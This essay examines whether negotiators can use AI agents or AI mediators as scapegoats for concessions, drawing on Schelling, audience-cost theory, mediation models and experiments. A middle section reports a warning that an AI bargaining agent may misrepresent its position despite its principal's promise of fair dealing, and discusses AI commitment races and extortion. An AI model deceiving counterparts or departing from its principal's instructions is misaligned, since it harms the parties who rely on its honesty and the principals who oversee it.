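# Blaming the machine: AI agents and AI mediators as cover for concessions

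## Why conceding costs more than the thing conceded

A concession here means any move from one's stated demand towards the other side's position. Negotiators often refuse terms they would privately accept, because conceding makes them look weak to the other side and disloyal to their own. When they do settle, they like to be able to blame somebody else, such as a mediator who suggested the figure or a court that ruled on it. More recently, some have argued that people could blame artificial intelligence (AI) instead, and would settle more disputes as a result.

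Suppose a union leader has told her members and the newspapers that she will accept nothing below 8%. The employer offers 4%, but she would privately accept 6%, and the employer would pay it. Both prefer 6% to a strike, so they should reach a deal if money is the only consideration. But by signing at 6%, the leader loses more than two points of pay. Her members and the employer learn that 8% was not her real minimum, and the employer will remember this next year. She will sign only if the advantage of 6% over a strike outweighs the harm she suffers from backing down. Otherwise, her members will strike over a gap that neither negotiator thinks is worth a strike.

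The economist Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a concession both brings a negotiator closer to the opponent's position and changes the opponent's estimate of her firmness. It may expose her earlier commitment as a fraud and make the opponent sceptical of the next one. Anyone about to concede therefore needs an "excuse", he wrote, preferably one that persuades the opponent. He also noticed that a bargain's effect on a negotiator's reputation may depend less on the final terms than on how firmly she kept to her opening position. On that view, settling at 6% would do the leader little harm after an opening demand of 6.5%, but a good deal after "nothing below 8%".

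She was not necessarily foolish to name a figure in public. Schelling describes union officials who mean to insist on $2, expect management to counter with $1.60, and persuade their members that settling for much less than $2 would be incompetent. The demand then has force because retreating would damage the officials, and management can see that they could not accept less even if they wanted to. The tactic goes wrong when management cannot or will not meet the figure, because the officials cannot back down without looking incompetent to their own members.

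### What a negotiator loses, and before whom

Face, an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, is the standing a person claims before others. Visible weakness or humiliation damages it. Kang (1991), in *Face Strategies in Negotiation*, reviewed the idea's use in bargaining research and singled out two images that negotiators try to maintain: firmness, or appearing reluctant to concede, and flexibility, or appearing willing to. They need some of each, because firmness gets better terms and flexibility prevents deadlock. So a concession is not always a pure loss of face, and a leader who never concedes may look unreasonable.

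The research that Kang reviewed distinguishes between two losses a negotiator can suffer by conceding. Position loss is what the negotiator gives up in substance, and image loss comes from looking weak, which leads others to expect further concessions. Among human negotiators, concern for face can block a deal that would benefit everyone. In *Face Threat Sensitivity in Negotiations*, White, Tynan and colleagues (2004) found that buyers and sellers reached such deals less often when the seller was highly sensitive to threats to face.

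An audience cost is the penalty that constituents impose on a leader who backs down from a public position. Constituents are the people a negotiator answers to, such as union members, shareholders or voters. The term comes from the study of international crises. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Snyder and Borghard (2011) point out in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that Fearon separated this penalty from the loss of the disputed thing itself, which is the same whenever the leader gives way. In the pay dispute, 6% is two points short of the demand on the first day and in the fifth week of a strike, but accepting it becomes harder to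 explain to the members every week.

Researchers disagree about how large audience costs are. Snyder and Borghard looked for them in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would commit them, and publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether leaders did what they had said. Publics also cared about national honour, whether or not the leader had made an explicit threat. The study covered states, not unions, and no machine was involved. Still, it suggests that a better explanation may not solve the union leader's problem. If the members are angry about 6% itself, explaining why she dropped 8% will not help her much. The study was about the penalty at home, so it leaves open what the employer concludes about her.

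The members' complaint also depends on what they compare the settlement with. They will blame her for bluffing if they compare it with a quiet deal at 6% from the start, and for giving in if they compare it with a strike. An excuse that answers one complaint may not answer the other.

A concession therefore has three observers. The counterpart wants to know what else the negotiator will give up, and her constituents want to know whether she fought for them. The third observer is the negotiator herself, whose self-respect is at stake even if nobody else is watching. Johnson (1971), in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, suggested that a person with a strong need to save face takes a threat as an attack on his self-image rather than a bid for money, though he based this on only twenty male students. Self-respect differs from face in Goffman's sense, which is public,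 and is harder to protect with a story because the leader knows that she would have taken 6% all along. An excuse might at most spare her the experience of giving in to a threat in person.

### The worry about automated bargaining

People back down much more often than they admit. Snyder and Borghard, drawing on older research into twentieth-century crises, list some ways to do so without admitting it. A leader can claim that the opponent's act was not the kind her threat covered, or that the other side also gave ground elsewhere. She can defer to the opinion of a neutral party, or insist that the case sets no precedent. Most of these work better if the original position was a little vague. Schelling mentions a similar method in pay talks, where the parties replace part of the wage figure with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. A union leader might return with 6%, some extra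 leave and a training fund, and tell the members that the package is as good as 8%.

Suppose the leader bargains through an AI agent, an AI system that can make or accept offers on behalf of one principal (a person, firm or state). Suppose also that the agent states its principal's limits faithfully and carries out whatever it threatens. If the leader gives it her true limit, it discloses 6% and she can't try for 8%. If she gives it 8% as a binding instruction, with a date for the strike, the strike starts on that date even though she would have settled. Either way she can no longer bluff. She also loses the vague wording and long adjournments that let a position soften without anyone announcing it.

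Writers on AI safety have mainly discussed this in terms of threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make credible commitments may also be able to make credible threats, which makes extortion easier and rewards brinkmanship. Such commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control, even over commitments made by mistake. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) foresees an arms race in which the assistants that serve their principals best are those that commit fastest and most firmly, possibly at other people's expense. Such a race could end with several parties locked into incompatible demands, a possibility raised in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. In the pay dispute,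 one agent would be fixed at 8% and another at 4%, and nobody could back down.

The group's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes, however, that credible commitments can also stabilise agreements that benefit everyone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* predicts that verifiable commitments will make some deals possible that people could not otherwise reach.

Openness can do harm even without a threat. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games between an attacker and a defender in which an AI that knows a hidden fact tries to help the defender. In one game, the defender's payoff falls from 3 without the AI to 2 with it. The AI helps once the attacker has moved, but the attacker knows about the AI, and the game settles on a worse outcome for the defender. In another, the AI can speak publicly about the type of defender it serves, and it cannot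 stay silent about every type unless it can commit beforehand to an uninformative policy. These games concern attacks rather than concessions, but the pay dispute has a similar structure. If everyone knows that the leader's agent would confirm a floor of 8% if it were true, the employer can infer from the agent's silence that the floor is lower. A human negotiator's silence reveals less, because people keep quiet for many reasons. The paper's remedy would also apply here, since an agent that could credibly commit to disclosing nothing would restore the leader's privacy.

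The worry assumes that agents are faithful to their principals, and they may not be. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may misrepresent its bargaining position to get a deal, even where its principal has promised fair dealing, because it acts on its own interpretation at the moment of bargaining. Bluffing might therefore survive automation, but this does little to help a principal who did not choose the bluff and may not know it happened.

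Another difficulty is that complete candour would remove part of the problem it is supposed to cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, and its author does not expect those simplifications to change much about which remedies for AI conflict look promising. But they matter a great deal for loss of face. An employer that already knows the leader's floor is 6% learns nothing about her when she accepts 6%, so she loses no face with the employer. She would still have to explain to the members why she never asked for more. The worry is most serious in the mixed case, where negotiators still take public positions they do not mean and then give those positions to agents that enforce them.

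Some technical work tries to make failed bargaining less harmful. For example, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives an agent an additional goal and trains or instructs it to respond to threats against that goal exactly as it responds to threats against the original one. The counter-argument about blame starts instead from the observation that an AI system involved in the bargaining also gives negotiators something new to blame.

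### The counter-argument

On this view automation closes some of the old ways out and opens another. A leader who can no longer blur the number may still be able to claim that the number was not her doing. The argument has four premises:

1. Much of a concession's cost lies in what observers infer from it.
2. Attributing the concession to a third party weakens that inference.
3. An AI agent or an AI mediator can be that third party.
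4. Counterparts and constituents accept the attribution.

An attribution is an observer's judgement about who or what caused a decision. A scapegoat, here, is a third party to whom a negotiator attributes a concession so that observers infer less about her. The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If two strangers haggle once, in private, over a used car, whoever concedes loses little except money, so a scapegoat wouldn't help. In the pay dispute, by contrast, the demand is public and the parties negotiate again every year. Whether blaming someone else then weakens the inference is a question of probability, though human mediators have long taken the blame for terms that both sides wanted.

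Schelling gives a reason to think that counterparts will often accept an excuse for conceding. He argues that a negotiator who wants a concession has to limit his own reward from it, or the other side won't concede. An employer that boasts about breaking the union makes the leader readier to strike, so it does better to accept her excuse in public. Whether or not they believe it, the managers may still plan next year's offer around 6%. The union's members have less reason to accept the excuse politely, and those who suspect that she was soft will want to find out whether it is true.

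The excuse also weakens the leader's position if the other side expects it. Schelling observes that a commitment is weaker when the committed party has an "out". If the employer knows that the leader can blame a machine, it knows she can come down from 8% with little harm to herself, and it may stay at 4% for longer. She can settle more easily, but she loses some of the bargaining power she hoped to gain by naming 8%.

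The leader's excuse depends on which kind of machine she blames. An AI agent acts for her alone, within a mandate (the limits and instructions she gives it), and the terms it provisionally accepts may need her approval, or ratification. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes autonomous negotiating agents as already changing how counterparties reach deals. If her agent settles at 6%, she can tell the members that it misjudged and that she would have held out, but they can ask who wrote the mandate. An AI mediator serves both sides and may propose terms but cannot impose them. If it proposes 6%, she can say that the figure came from outside and that the employer had to accept it too. She doesn't have to claim that anyone made a mistake, but she must still agree in her own name. Schelling recommended bargaining agents as a way to avoid conceding, because a principal who has given an agent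 instructions that are hard to change can stand firm behind them. Blaming an agent for a concession relies on the same loss of control. If the members know that she could have overruled the agent at any point before it settled, they have good reason to treat the 6% as her concession.

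## When blaming someone else for a concession can work

A scapegoat succeeds if observers think the negotiator less weak than they would have if she had made the same concession on her own. "Weak" here means likely to give way under pressure, which an employer wants to know about a union leader before next year's talks. If the leader settles at 6% on a mediator's proposal, the scapegoat has succeeded if she looks less weak than a leader who signed for 6% without a mediator, even if she doesn't look strong.

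Psychologists call the inference behind this "discounting". *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) describes it as reasoning in which the presence of one cause casts doubt on another. For example, a colleague who arrives late seems less disorganised once you hear that the trains were running badly. People reason like this, but they tend to shift their judgement less than the probabilities warrant, so the calculations below may overstate how much an excuse helps.

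Negotiators use a scapegoat to excuse a concession, but they say "my hands are tied" to excuse a refusal. In Schelling's example, union officials who had promised their members $2 could use that promise to refuse any lower offer. The two excuses can conflict, because a leader who spends a month insisting that her executive committee forbids anything below 8% can hardly say afterwards that the committee made her take 6%.

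Blaming someone for a concession also differs from blaming someone for harm. When a hospital blames a supplier for a faulty device, a patient has suffered and the argument is over who is responsible. A concession may harm nobody, and observers mostly want to know what it reveals about the negotiator. Still, responsibility matters to constituents. Carson (2011), in *Blame Dynamics and Audience Cost Theory*, points out that an audience punishes a leader for backing down only if it both dislikes the broken commitment and blames the leader for it. A scapegoat can change whom the audience blames, but not whether it dislikes the broken commitment.

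Blaming someone else also differs from keeping offers secret, because it gives observers a reason for a concession they can see instead of hiding the concession from them.

Some concessions harm the side making them in ways that blaming someone else can't reduce. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* (Buzard and Horne, 2017) gives the example of Israeli settlements on hilltops that hostile forces could later use as military outposts. When Israel abandons a settlement, it generally bulldozes the buildings first. The hilltop would have the same military value even if a mediator had proposed the withdrawal.

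### An illustrative calculation

In this invented example, observers think there is a 0.40 probability that a leader is weak. A weak leader concedes directly with probability 0.9, and a firm one with probability 0.3. Out of 100 such leaders, 40 are weak, and 36 of those concede. The other 60 are firm, and 18 of those concede. So 36 of the 54 who concede are weak, and an observer who sees a direct concession should raise the probability that the leader is weak from 0.40 to 0.67.

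Suppose instead that a neutral mediator proposes the same terms, and that weak leaders accept with probability 0.95 and firm ones with probability 0.70. Firm leaders accept this often because they may take a reasonable figure from an outsider that they would never have offered themselves. Of the 80 leaders who accept, 38 are weak and 42 are firm, so the probability that a leader is weak rises only from 0.40 to about 0.48 once she accepts.

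Almost all of the improvement comes from firm leaders accepting more often. If they had still conceded with probability 0.3, the observer's belief would have reached 0.68, and the mediator would have provided no cover. The excuse works because people who are not weak also accept the proposal. It slightly hurts leaders who refuse, because turning down the employer directly lowers the belief that a leader is weak to 0.09, while turning down the mediator lowers it only to 0.10. A scapegoat makes conceding less informative, but it cannot improve the reputation of leaders in general, because the belief averaged over everyone who accepts or refuses stays at 0.40.

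An AI agent can have a similar effect. Suppose it concedes on its own judgement half the time, regardless of what the leader wants, and follows her inclination the other half. A weak leader's agent then concedes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and a firm leader's with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. After a concession, the belief is about 0.49, nearly as good as with the mediator.

### When only those who need the excuse use it

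The calculation assumed that every leader had an agent. Suppose instead that leaders choose whether to use one, and that 80% of weak leaders do but only 20% of firm ones. A concession through an agent then raises the belief that the leader is weak to about 0.80, which is worse for the leader than the 0.67 from conceding directly.

| How the concession comes about | Probability if weak | Probability if firm | Belief that the leader is weak |
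|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| By accepting a neutral proposal | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Through an AI agent that everyone uses | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Through an AI agent that mostly weak leaders use | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Most of the damage to the leader happens when she appoints the agent, before it has made an offer. Of every 100 leaders, 44 delegate, and 32 of those are weak, so the appointment alone raises the belief that she is weak to 0.73. The concession adds only 0.07. The agent absorbs blame as before, but hiring it has already made the leader look weak.

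Meanwhile, a leader who concedes in her own name looks surprisingly good. Only 8 of the 56 leaders without agents are weak, so observers put the probability that she is weak at 0.14 before she concedes and only 0.33 afterward, still below the 0.40 they would assign to a leader they knew nothing about. The excuse would therefore hurt the leaders it was meant to protect, though this pattern might not last, because weak leaders who noticed it would stop delegating.

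A weak leader is three times as likely as a firm one to concede directly, but only about 1.5 times as likely to concede through an agent that everyone uses. Using the agent therefore remains better than conceding directly as long as weak leaders delegate no more than about twice as often as firm ones. For the mediator's proposal, the limit is slightly higher, at about 2.2 times.

Lawyers worry about the same thing. An article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, warns them that if they suggest mediation, the other side will assume they are desperate to settle. It adds that claiming to want only to save both sides money has limited effect, because parties see through it. This is one practitioner's opinion, without data, but it is consistent with the calculation. The problem doesn't arise when a court sends every case to mediation, because attending then doesn't show that a party is eager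 to settle.

A social norm might stop acceptance of a mediator from signaling weakness, even if nobody is forced to accept one. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2002) modeled international mediation and found that if people take the rejection of a mediator as a sign of weakness, even irresolute states will accept one, including one biased against them. Because weak and firm states then both accept, accepting doesn't reveal whether a state is weak or firm. The lawyers fear the opposite norm, under which asking for a mediator is embarrassing.

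### What else the excuse needs

The more closely an agent follows its principal's wishes, the less cover it provides for a concession. If the leader's agent used its own judgement only one time in ten, a concession would raise the belief to 0.62, hardly better than conceding directly. If the agent ignored her altogether, the belief would stay at 0.40, but she would have no say in the settlement.

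The leader's instructions to her agent also matter. Suppose weak leaders tell their agents to settle, while firm leaders tell theirs to concede only when they would have done so themselves. The probability of a concession is then 1 for a weak leader and 0.3 for a firm one, and observers who see a concession put the probability that the leader is weak at 0.69. Observers who can read the instructions will blame the leader who wrote them. Keeping the instructions secret gives limited protection, because observers who suspect that weak leaders write softer instructions will reach much the same conclusion without reading them. A standard mandate that everyone knows both weak and firm leaders use would be safer.

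Observers also need a believable reason for the third party's choice. If the mediator proposes 6% because comparable unions settled at 6%, members learn little about the leader from the figure. But if they suspect that she privately told the mediator she would take 6%, the proposal is evidence against her.

The mediator's motives can also make the excuse less believable. Kydd argues that a mediator who only wants to prevent war will tell each side that the other is ready to fight, whether or not that is true, so neither side should believe it. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, failed to convince Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Kydd attributes this to American sympathies, which were neutral at best and leaned towards Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to back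 down over Kosovo, which Kydd attributes to Russia being on Serbia's side. By the same reasoning, union members might doubt a neutral mediator who says that the employer would never have gone above 6%, but believe one who openly sympathises with unions. This is a problem for the union's leader, because a mediator who is close to the union looks less independent of her.

### Careless instead of weak

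An excuse can work and still leave the leader worse off. Suppose, again only for illustration, that observers assign a 0.20 probability to her being careless in choosing and supervising agents. If careless leaders' agents exceed their principals' wishes half the time, and careful leaders' agents do so one time in ten, then hearing that her agent went too far raises that probability to 0.56. The members now think she is less weak but more negligent, which they may not consider an improvement. In Carson's terms, they can still find her blameworthy, for a different reason.

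An employer can expect further concessions even from a firm leader if she does not control her agent, and it may ask to deal with the agent again next year. Saying "the agent went too far" therefore protects her against the employer only if the employer thinks it won't happen again, for instance because she has replaced the agent or tightened its mandate. A leader who accepts a mediator's proposal mostly avoids this problem because she doesn't claim that anything went wrong.

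### Mediators who hide what each side admits

Economists have modelled a related problem, although their mediators mostly hide information and do not take blame. Roger Myerson showed that a mediator with no money, no power and no private knowledge of the dispute can still make peace more likely. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) explains his result through what Myerson called obfuscation, in which each side confides in the mediator and the mediator's recommendation leaves each side unsure what the other confided.

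The best rule for such a mediator comes from Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*. In their model, two parties contest a prize that shrinks if they fight, and each knows only whether it is itself strong or weak. In the version Casella and colleagues used, the prize is 100, or 70 after a fight. Equals who fight split the 70, and a strong party takes all of it from a weak one. Half the players are strong. If both tell the mediator they are weak, it proposes 50 each. If only one claims to be strong, it proposes 70 to 30 in that party's favour five times out of eight, and otherwise 50 each. If both claim to be strong, it proposes 50 each half the time and otherwise walks out, and they fight.

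A strong party that receives a proposal of 50 would rather fight if its opponent is weak, because it would win 70, and accept if its opponent is strong, because fighting would bring only 35. It can't tell from the proposal which opponent it faces. If everyone has told the truth, the chance that the opponent is weak is three in seven, so fighting is worth exactly 50 on average and the strong party may as well accept. A weak opponent therefore receives half even though it admitted its weakness. If both sides follow the rule, they settle 87.5% of the time.

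The mediator's threat to walk out stops weak parties from claiming to be strong, as they all would without it. In this model, a mediator who can commit to walking out does as well as an arbitrator who can impose terms, and does better than simple direct talks when a fight would be very damaging or the parties know little about each other.

Whether the result applies to a pay dispute depends on what the parties are hiding. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for a mediator when each side hides its own cost of fighting rather than its chance of winning. The union leader hides the smallest rise she would accept to avoid a strike. That looks more like a private cost, so Fey and Ramsay's result may be the one that applies.

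Another model starts from her actual fear. John Dunlop, a veteran mediator and former American secretary of labor, observed that near the end of a negotiation each side wants the other to move first, because any move may suggest that it will accept the other side's whole position. He proposed that the mediator ask each side separately whether it would accept a package, and announce a deal if both said yes. Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, modelled this proposal with negotiators who are either flexible or completely inflexible, and found that it does not work if the mediator is perfectly reliable. A flexible negotiator who says yes and then hears of no deal learns that the other side said no and is probably inflexible, so she becomes more willing to give in completely. Her opponent can foresee this, and therefore has less reason to compromise in the first place.

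In Fanning's solution, the mediator occasionally fails to announce a deal that both sides have accepted. A negotiator who accepted and hears nothing can then suppose that the mediator was at fault. This makes the mediator a scapegoat for a failure to agree, not for a concession. In the symmetric version, even the best possible mediator improves on direct bargaining only if the negotiators dislike risk or if their demands are large compared with the probability that they are inflexible. A later paper, *Optimal Dynamic Mediation* (Fanning, 2023), concludes that the best mediator asks both sides for their private information at once but waits before suggesting agreements.

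Complete cover is possible in theory. Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, considers a mediator who must prevent war in every case. Such a mediator can't punish exaggeration by letting the parties fight, so leaders of every type send the same message and reveal nothing about themselves. But the settlement has to satisfy the toughest possible leader on each side, and there may not be enough to divide to satisfy both.

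### A laboratory test

Casella and colleagues tested the model of Hörner and colleagues on 144 subjects, mostly undergraduates, in 12 sessions. The subjects played for money, anonymously and against a new opponent each round. In some rounds they sent messages about their strength directly to their opponent. In others they sent the messages confidentially to a mediator, who was either another subject or a computer. The computer followed the optimal rule, which everyone could see on a screen throughout. Because it was a fixed program, the experiment provides little evidence about an AI system that chooses its own proposals.

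Half the sessions made half the players strong, and the others made a third of them strong.

| | Weak players admitting weakness (half strong) | Weak players admitting weakness (a third strong) | Peaceful outcomes (half strong) | Peaceful outcomes (a third strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 31% | 30% | 57% | 49% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 49% | 50% | 40% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
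| Best case in theory, with the computer | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 77.8% |

Weak players were about twice as willing to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. Yet they reached peaceful outcomes no more often than players who had talked directly, and far less often than the theory allows.

The rule's arithmetic explains part of the shortfall. When half the players are strong and everyone has told the truth, a strong player is indifferent between accepting 50 and fighting. Any suspicion that someone lied makes fighting the better choice. Strong players who had honestly reported their strength rejected more than a third of the proposals of 50 they received. Weak players who lied also caused the computer to walk out more often.

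When a third of the players are strong, the rule hides nothing, because each side can work out the other's message from the proposal. There was still less peace than expected. Strong players sometimes claimed to be weak and then turned down the 50 the computer proposed. This made little difference to their earnings, which may be why they went on doing it. Casella and colleagues point out that many ways of playing the game barely reduce an individual's earnings but still produce a lot of conflict.

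The computer had a published rule and was certain to follow it, while the human mediators were untrained and had made no commitment to walk out, so the experiment does not show that people trust machines more than human mediators. The subjects also had nothing to explain to anyone, since they had taken no public position and had no constituents. The experiment supports the idea that people will admit weakness in private if a third party filters what they say, but it did not test whether blaming that third party changes anyone's opinion of a concession.

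### Closed doors

Negotiators can also protect themselves by bargaining in secret. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models negotiations in which principals are unsure how skilled their agents are. It finds that when principals can watch the whole negotiation, less skilled agents bargain more aggressively to impress them, and talks drag on or fail more often. Bargaining is more efficient when principals see only the result.

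But secrecy can also hurt a leader. Malis and Smith (2021), in *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy*, model a leader who offers a concession in return for a foreign leader's visit, which she hopes will discourage rivals at home. If the rivals can watch the bargaining, she never gains from such a deal, and the visit can take place only if the bargaining is secret. But if it is secret and the rivals already expect the foreign leader to want a concession, she cannot prove that she gave none. She then has to make a large concession to get the visit, and may end up worse off than if she had been diplomatically isolated. When observers will guess at what they can't see, a scapegoat may serve a leader better than secrecy because it gives them an explanation.

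Letting constituents watch a negotiation can strengthen their negotiator. In the model of *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents who can watch may end the talks if the other side rejects an offer. That makes the other side less likely to reject offers, so the negotiator can demand more. A union leader who moves bargaining behind closed doors to make conceding easier may therefore have to concede more.

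### Belief and acknowledgement

The probabilities in the worked example describe what observers privately believe, which can be quite different from what they say. For the reason Schelling gave, an employer that wants the deal signed may publicly accept an excuse it doubts. Judging whether an excuse worked therefore requires looking at later offers as well as at what people said about it.

The members learn little when the employer endorses the excuse, because an employer that wants the deal would endorse it whether or not it was true. Kydd's peace-minded mediator would likewise exaggerate each side's resolve.

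The union leader also can't always count on the employer to go along with her excuse out of politeness. In the model in *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000), Congress and the American president know each other's preferences, but voters don't know the president's. Congress sometimes sends him a bill that it knows he will veto, although both would prefer a compromise, because the veto makes him look extreme. In data from 1956 to 1992, a president's approval fell by about two percentage points after he vetoed a major bill. An employer that would rather see the union leader replaced has a similar reason to reject her excuse in public, even if it privately believes her. And an employer that went along with the excuse to get an agreement signed can stop once it is signed.

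## How human mediators take the blame between negotiators

Labour mediators gave negotiators excuses for conceding long before economists modelled the practice. Unlike an arbitrator, who decides the terms, a mediator can only suggest them. In 1954 the American economist Clark Kerr listed five ways a mediator can reduce industrial conflict. The mediator can calm the parties down, correct their mistakes about the situation, look for solutions, help them make "graceful retreats", and make continuing the conflict less attractive.

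The union leader needs the graceful retreat. If the mediator suggests 6%, she can come down from 8% without having offered to. In Kerr's account, mediators can also raise the cost of conflict, which Turkington's *Impasse Procedures* summarises as focusing public anger on the parties or threatening retribution. This makes refusing more painful but doesn't make conceding less embarrassing.

Kerr did not expect much from either method. He thought the general contribution of "tactical" mediation, which deals with a particular dispute, "cannot be large", and that changing the conditions in which workers and employers live together would achieve more. Turkington adds that an unskilled mediator can prevent a graceful retreat, and that a skilled one can help the parties fight. In what Kerr called "for-the-record" mediation, a union or an employer takes part mainly to convince the public that it has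 tried to settle, which makes a strike easier for it to justify.

Practitioners also disagreed about the mediator's main job. According to *The Impact of Alternative Modes of Third Party Intervention* (Bigoness, 1974), one Californian conciliator thought that mediators should help negotiators meet their own side's psychological as well as economic needs. Others thought that a mediator's first task was to pressure the parties until they changed their positions. Most of these writers had taken part in the disputes they described, so in the early 1960s psychologists began to test mediation in the laboratory.

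### The same concession, with and without a mediator

The experiment closest to Kerr's graceful retreat is Pruitt and Johnson (1970), *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*. In it, 96 undergraduates played a game in which a buyer and a seller could trade only with each other and had one issue to settle. The opponent's offers followed a fixed schedule designed to discourage an early agreement. A mediator then suggested settling halfway between the two positions. The experimenters also varied the time pressure and how quickly the opponent moved towards agreement.

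The halfway suggestion produced substantial concessions. Students also conceded more under high time pressure, and when their opponent had conceded quickly rather than slowly. Pruitt and Johnson had expected the mediator to help most when time was short or the opponent was conceding little, but Bigoness reports that none of these combinations had a significant effect.

Concessions alone don't show that the mediator provided an excuse. People may move towards a halfway figure because it seems fair, or just because somebody has mentioned it. *It Takes Three to Tango* (Nissioti, 2022) reviews evidence of this second effect, called anchoring, in which a number put forward early in a negotiation pulls the settlement towards it. But anchoring wouldn't explain another of Pruitt and Johnson's findings, that the mediator relieved the sense of personal weakness people otherwise have when they concede.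 The relief was greatest for negotiators who felt torn about whether to give way.

This is relevant to the negotiator's self-respect, which seemed the hardest thing for an excuse to protect. The union leader may feel less weak accepting a mediator's proposal of 6% than offering 6% herself. The experiment could not show whether a real counterpart would also have thought her less weak, because the opponent's offers followed a preset schedule. The students also had no constituents to face afterwards.

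Podell and Knapp (1969) studied the negotiator who receives a concession. As Bigoness describes their experiment, college students played the union negotiator in wage talks. A research assistant posing as another student played management and followed a prearranged hard line. Once the talks deadlocked, the assistant and the experimenter pressed the student to accept mediation. The student then received identical concessions on two issues, one directly from management and one through the mediator.

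Students accepted the concession more readily when it came through the mediator. Podell and Knapp concluded that such a concession gives "less of an impression of weakening of bargaining position" than one made directly. If they were right, an employer that raised its offer from 4% to 5% through a mediator would have less reason to fear that the union would now expect 6%.

There are other explanations for the result. Bigoness points out that the mediator was evidently a professor, so the students may have assumed that management, supposedly another student, would not refuse his proposal either. The experiment also had no group that bargained without a mediator, and management had conceded so little that the students had no other way to settle. More fundamentally, accepting an offer doesn't show that the students thought management was firm. They may have accepted because they thought it had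 nothing more to give, or because the offer looked better when it did not come from management.

The second possibility is an example of reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. In the 1980s the psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues asked passers-by about a plan for cutting nuclear weapons. People liked the plan much less when they heard it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, than when they heard it came from President Ronald Reagan. They liked it nearly as much from neutral analysts as from Reagan.

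Some of this discounting is reasonable. If the employer volunteers 6%, the union leader can infer that 6% doesn't hurt the employer much and that it might pay 7%. The discounting becomes a bias when she dislikes 6% only because the employer suggested it. A mediator's proposal can help with both the reasonable discounting and the bias, if she doesn't suspect that the employer supplied the figure.

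A mediator can make an offer more attractive to the person who receives it, by overcoming reactive devaluation, and can protect the person who gives way, by serving as a scapegoat. A mediator who proposes 6% may do both, because each side gives something up and gets something. This is useful in practice but makes experiments hard to interpret, because a mediator could produce more settlements without anybody thinking better of the people who conceded.

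### Bargainers who wait for the mediator

*Style of third party intervention, face-saving and bargaining behavior* (Johnson and Tullar, 1972) reported a less encouraging result two years after Pruitt and Johnson's experiment. Johnson and Tullar gave pairs of bargainers different expectations about what would happen if they failed to agree. Some expected a mediator to suggest terms, some expected an arbitrator to impose them, some expected a third party to choose the better of the bargainers' own proposals, and the rest expected nobody to intervene.

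The experimenters put video and sound recorders in the room to make some subjects worry about losing face. They said they were making a training film about "novice bargaining" to show in local classes.

Among the people who thought they were being filmed, those who expected no intervention came closest to agreement. Those who expected a mediator or an arbitrator stayed moderately far apart, and those who expected someone to choose between their proposals stayed farthest apart. Without the recorders, every pair that expected arbitration settled before it happened, while the pairs that expected mediation were the farthest from agreement. According to Bigoness, pairs who received a suggestion from the mediator were no more likely to agree afterwards than pairs who did not.

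Johnson and Tullar concluded that people with a strong need to save face are more willing to let an outsider resolve the conflict. On that reading, they hold back concessions until a mediator steps in because conceding is less embarrassing then. But they may also hold back because an early concession would cost them money. If a union leader asks for 8% and the employer offers 4%, a mediator who splits the difference will propose 6%. If the union leader has already come down to 7%, the mediator will propose 5.5%.

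Bigoness found a similar pattern in an experiment on simulated labour negotiations. Pairs who expected mediation settled only 2 of 20 contracts by themselves, compared with 7 of 20 for pairs who could agree to call in an arbitrator, 10 of 20 for those who faced compulsory arbitration, and 11 for those who expected no third party. Pairs who expected mediation also exchanged the fewest bids, which would make sense if they were waiting for the mediator. The threat of arbitration helped mainly when the conflict was mild. When it was severe, pairs who expected no third party left the fewest issues unresolved.

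These results mostly concern what people do before a mediator arrives, so they don't contradict the finding that a suggestion produces concessions once talks have stalled. Johnson and Tullar's result after the intervention is harder to reconcile with that finding. One difference is that Pruitt and Johnson measured how far one person moved, while Johnson and Tullar measured whether two people agreed. A mediator could bring the union leader from 8% to 7% and the employer from 4% to 5% without preventing a strike. Pruitt and Johnson also set up the deadlock themselves, so their mediator did not face two people who had each decided to wait.

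If this explanation is right, an excuse helps more when negotiators have not planned on having it. A union leader and an employer who know in January that a mediator will arrive in March may spend February repeating their positions of 8% and 4%. By March, the union leader will have said "nothing below 8%" many more times, so the mediator will have to cover for a more embarrassing concession.

The mediator's standing may matter too. In another experiment from 1972, described by Bigoness, 50 male graduate students conceded more when they expected a binding decision than when they expected a suggestion, but the effect was strong only on the union side. The instructions had described the mediator as an "advanced management trainee", which gave the union's negotiators a reason to settle before he became involved. But Vidmar (1971) found that mediators without any special status improved the work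 of negotiating groups whose members represented organisations. He judged the solutions the groups wrote, so his result supports mediation in general but is only weak evidence about blame.

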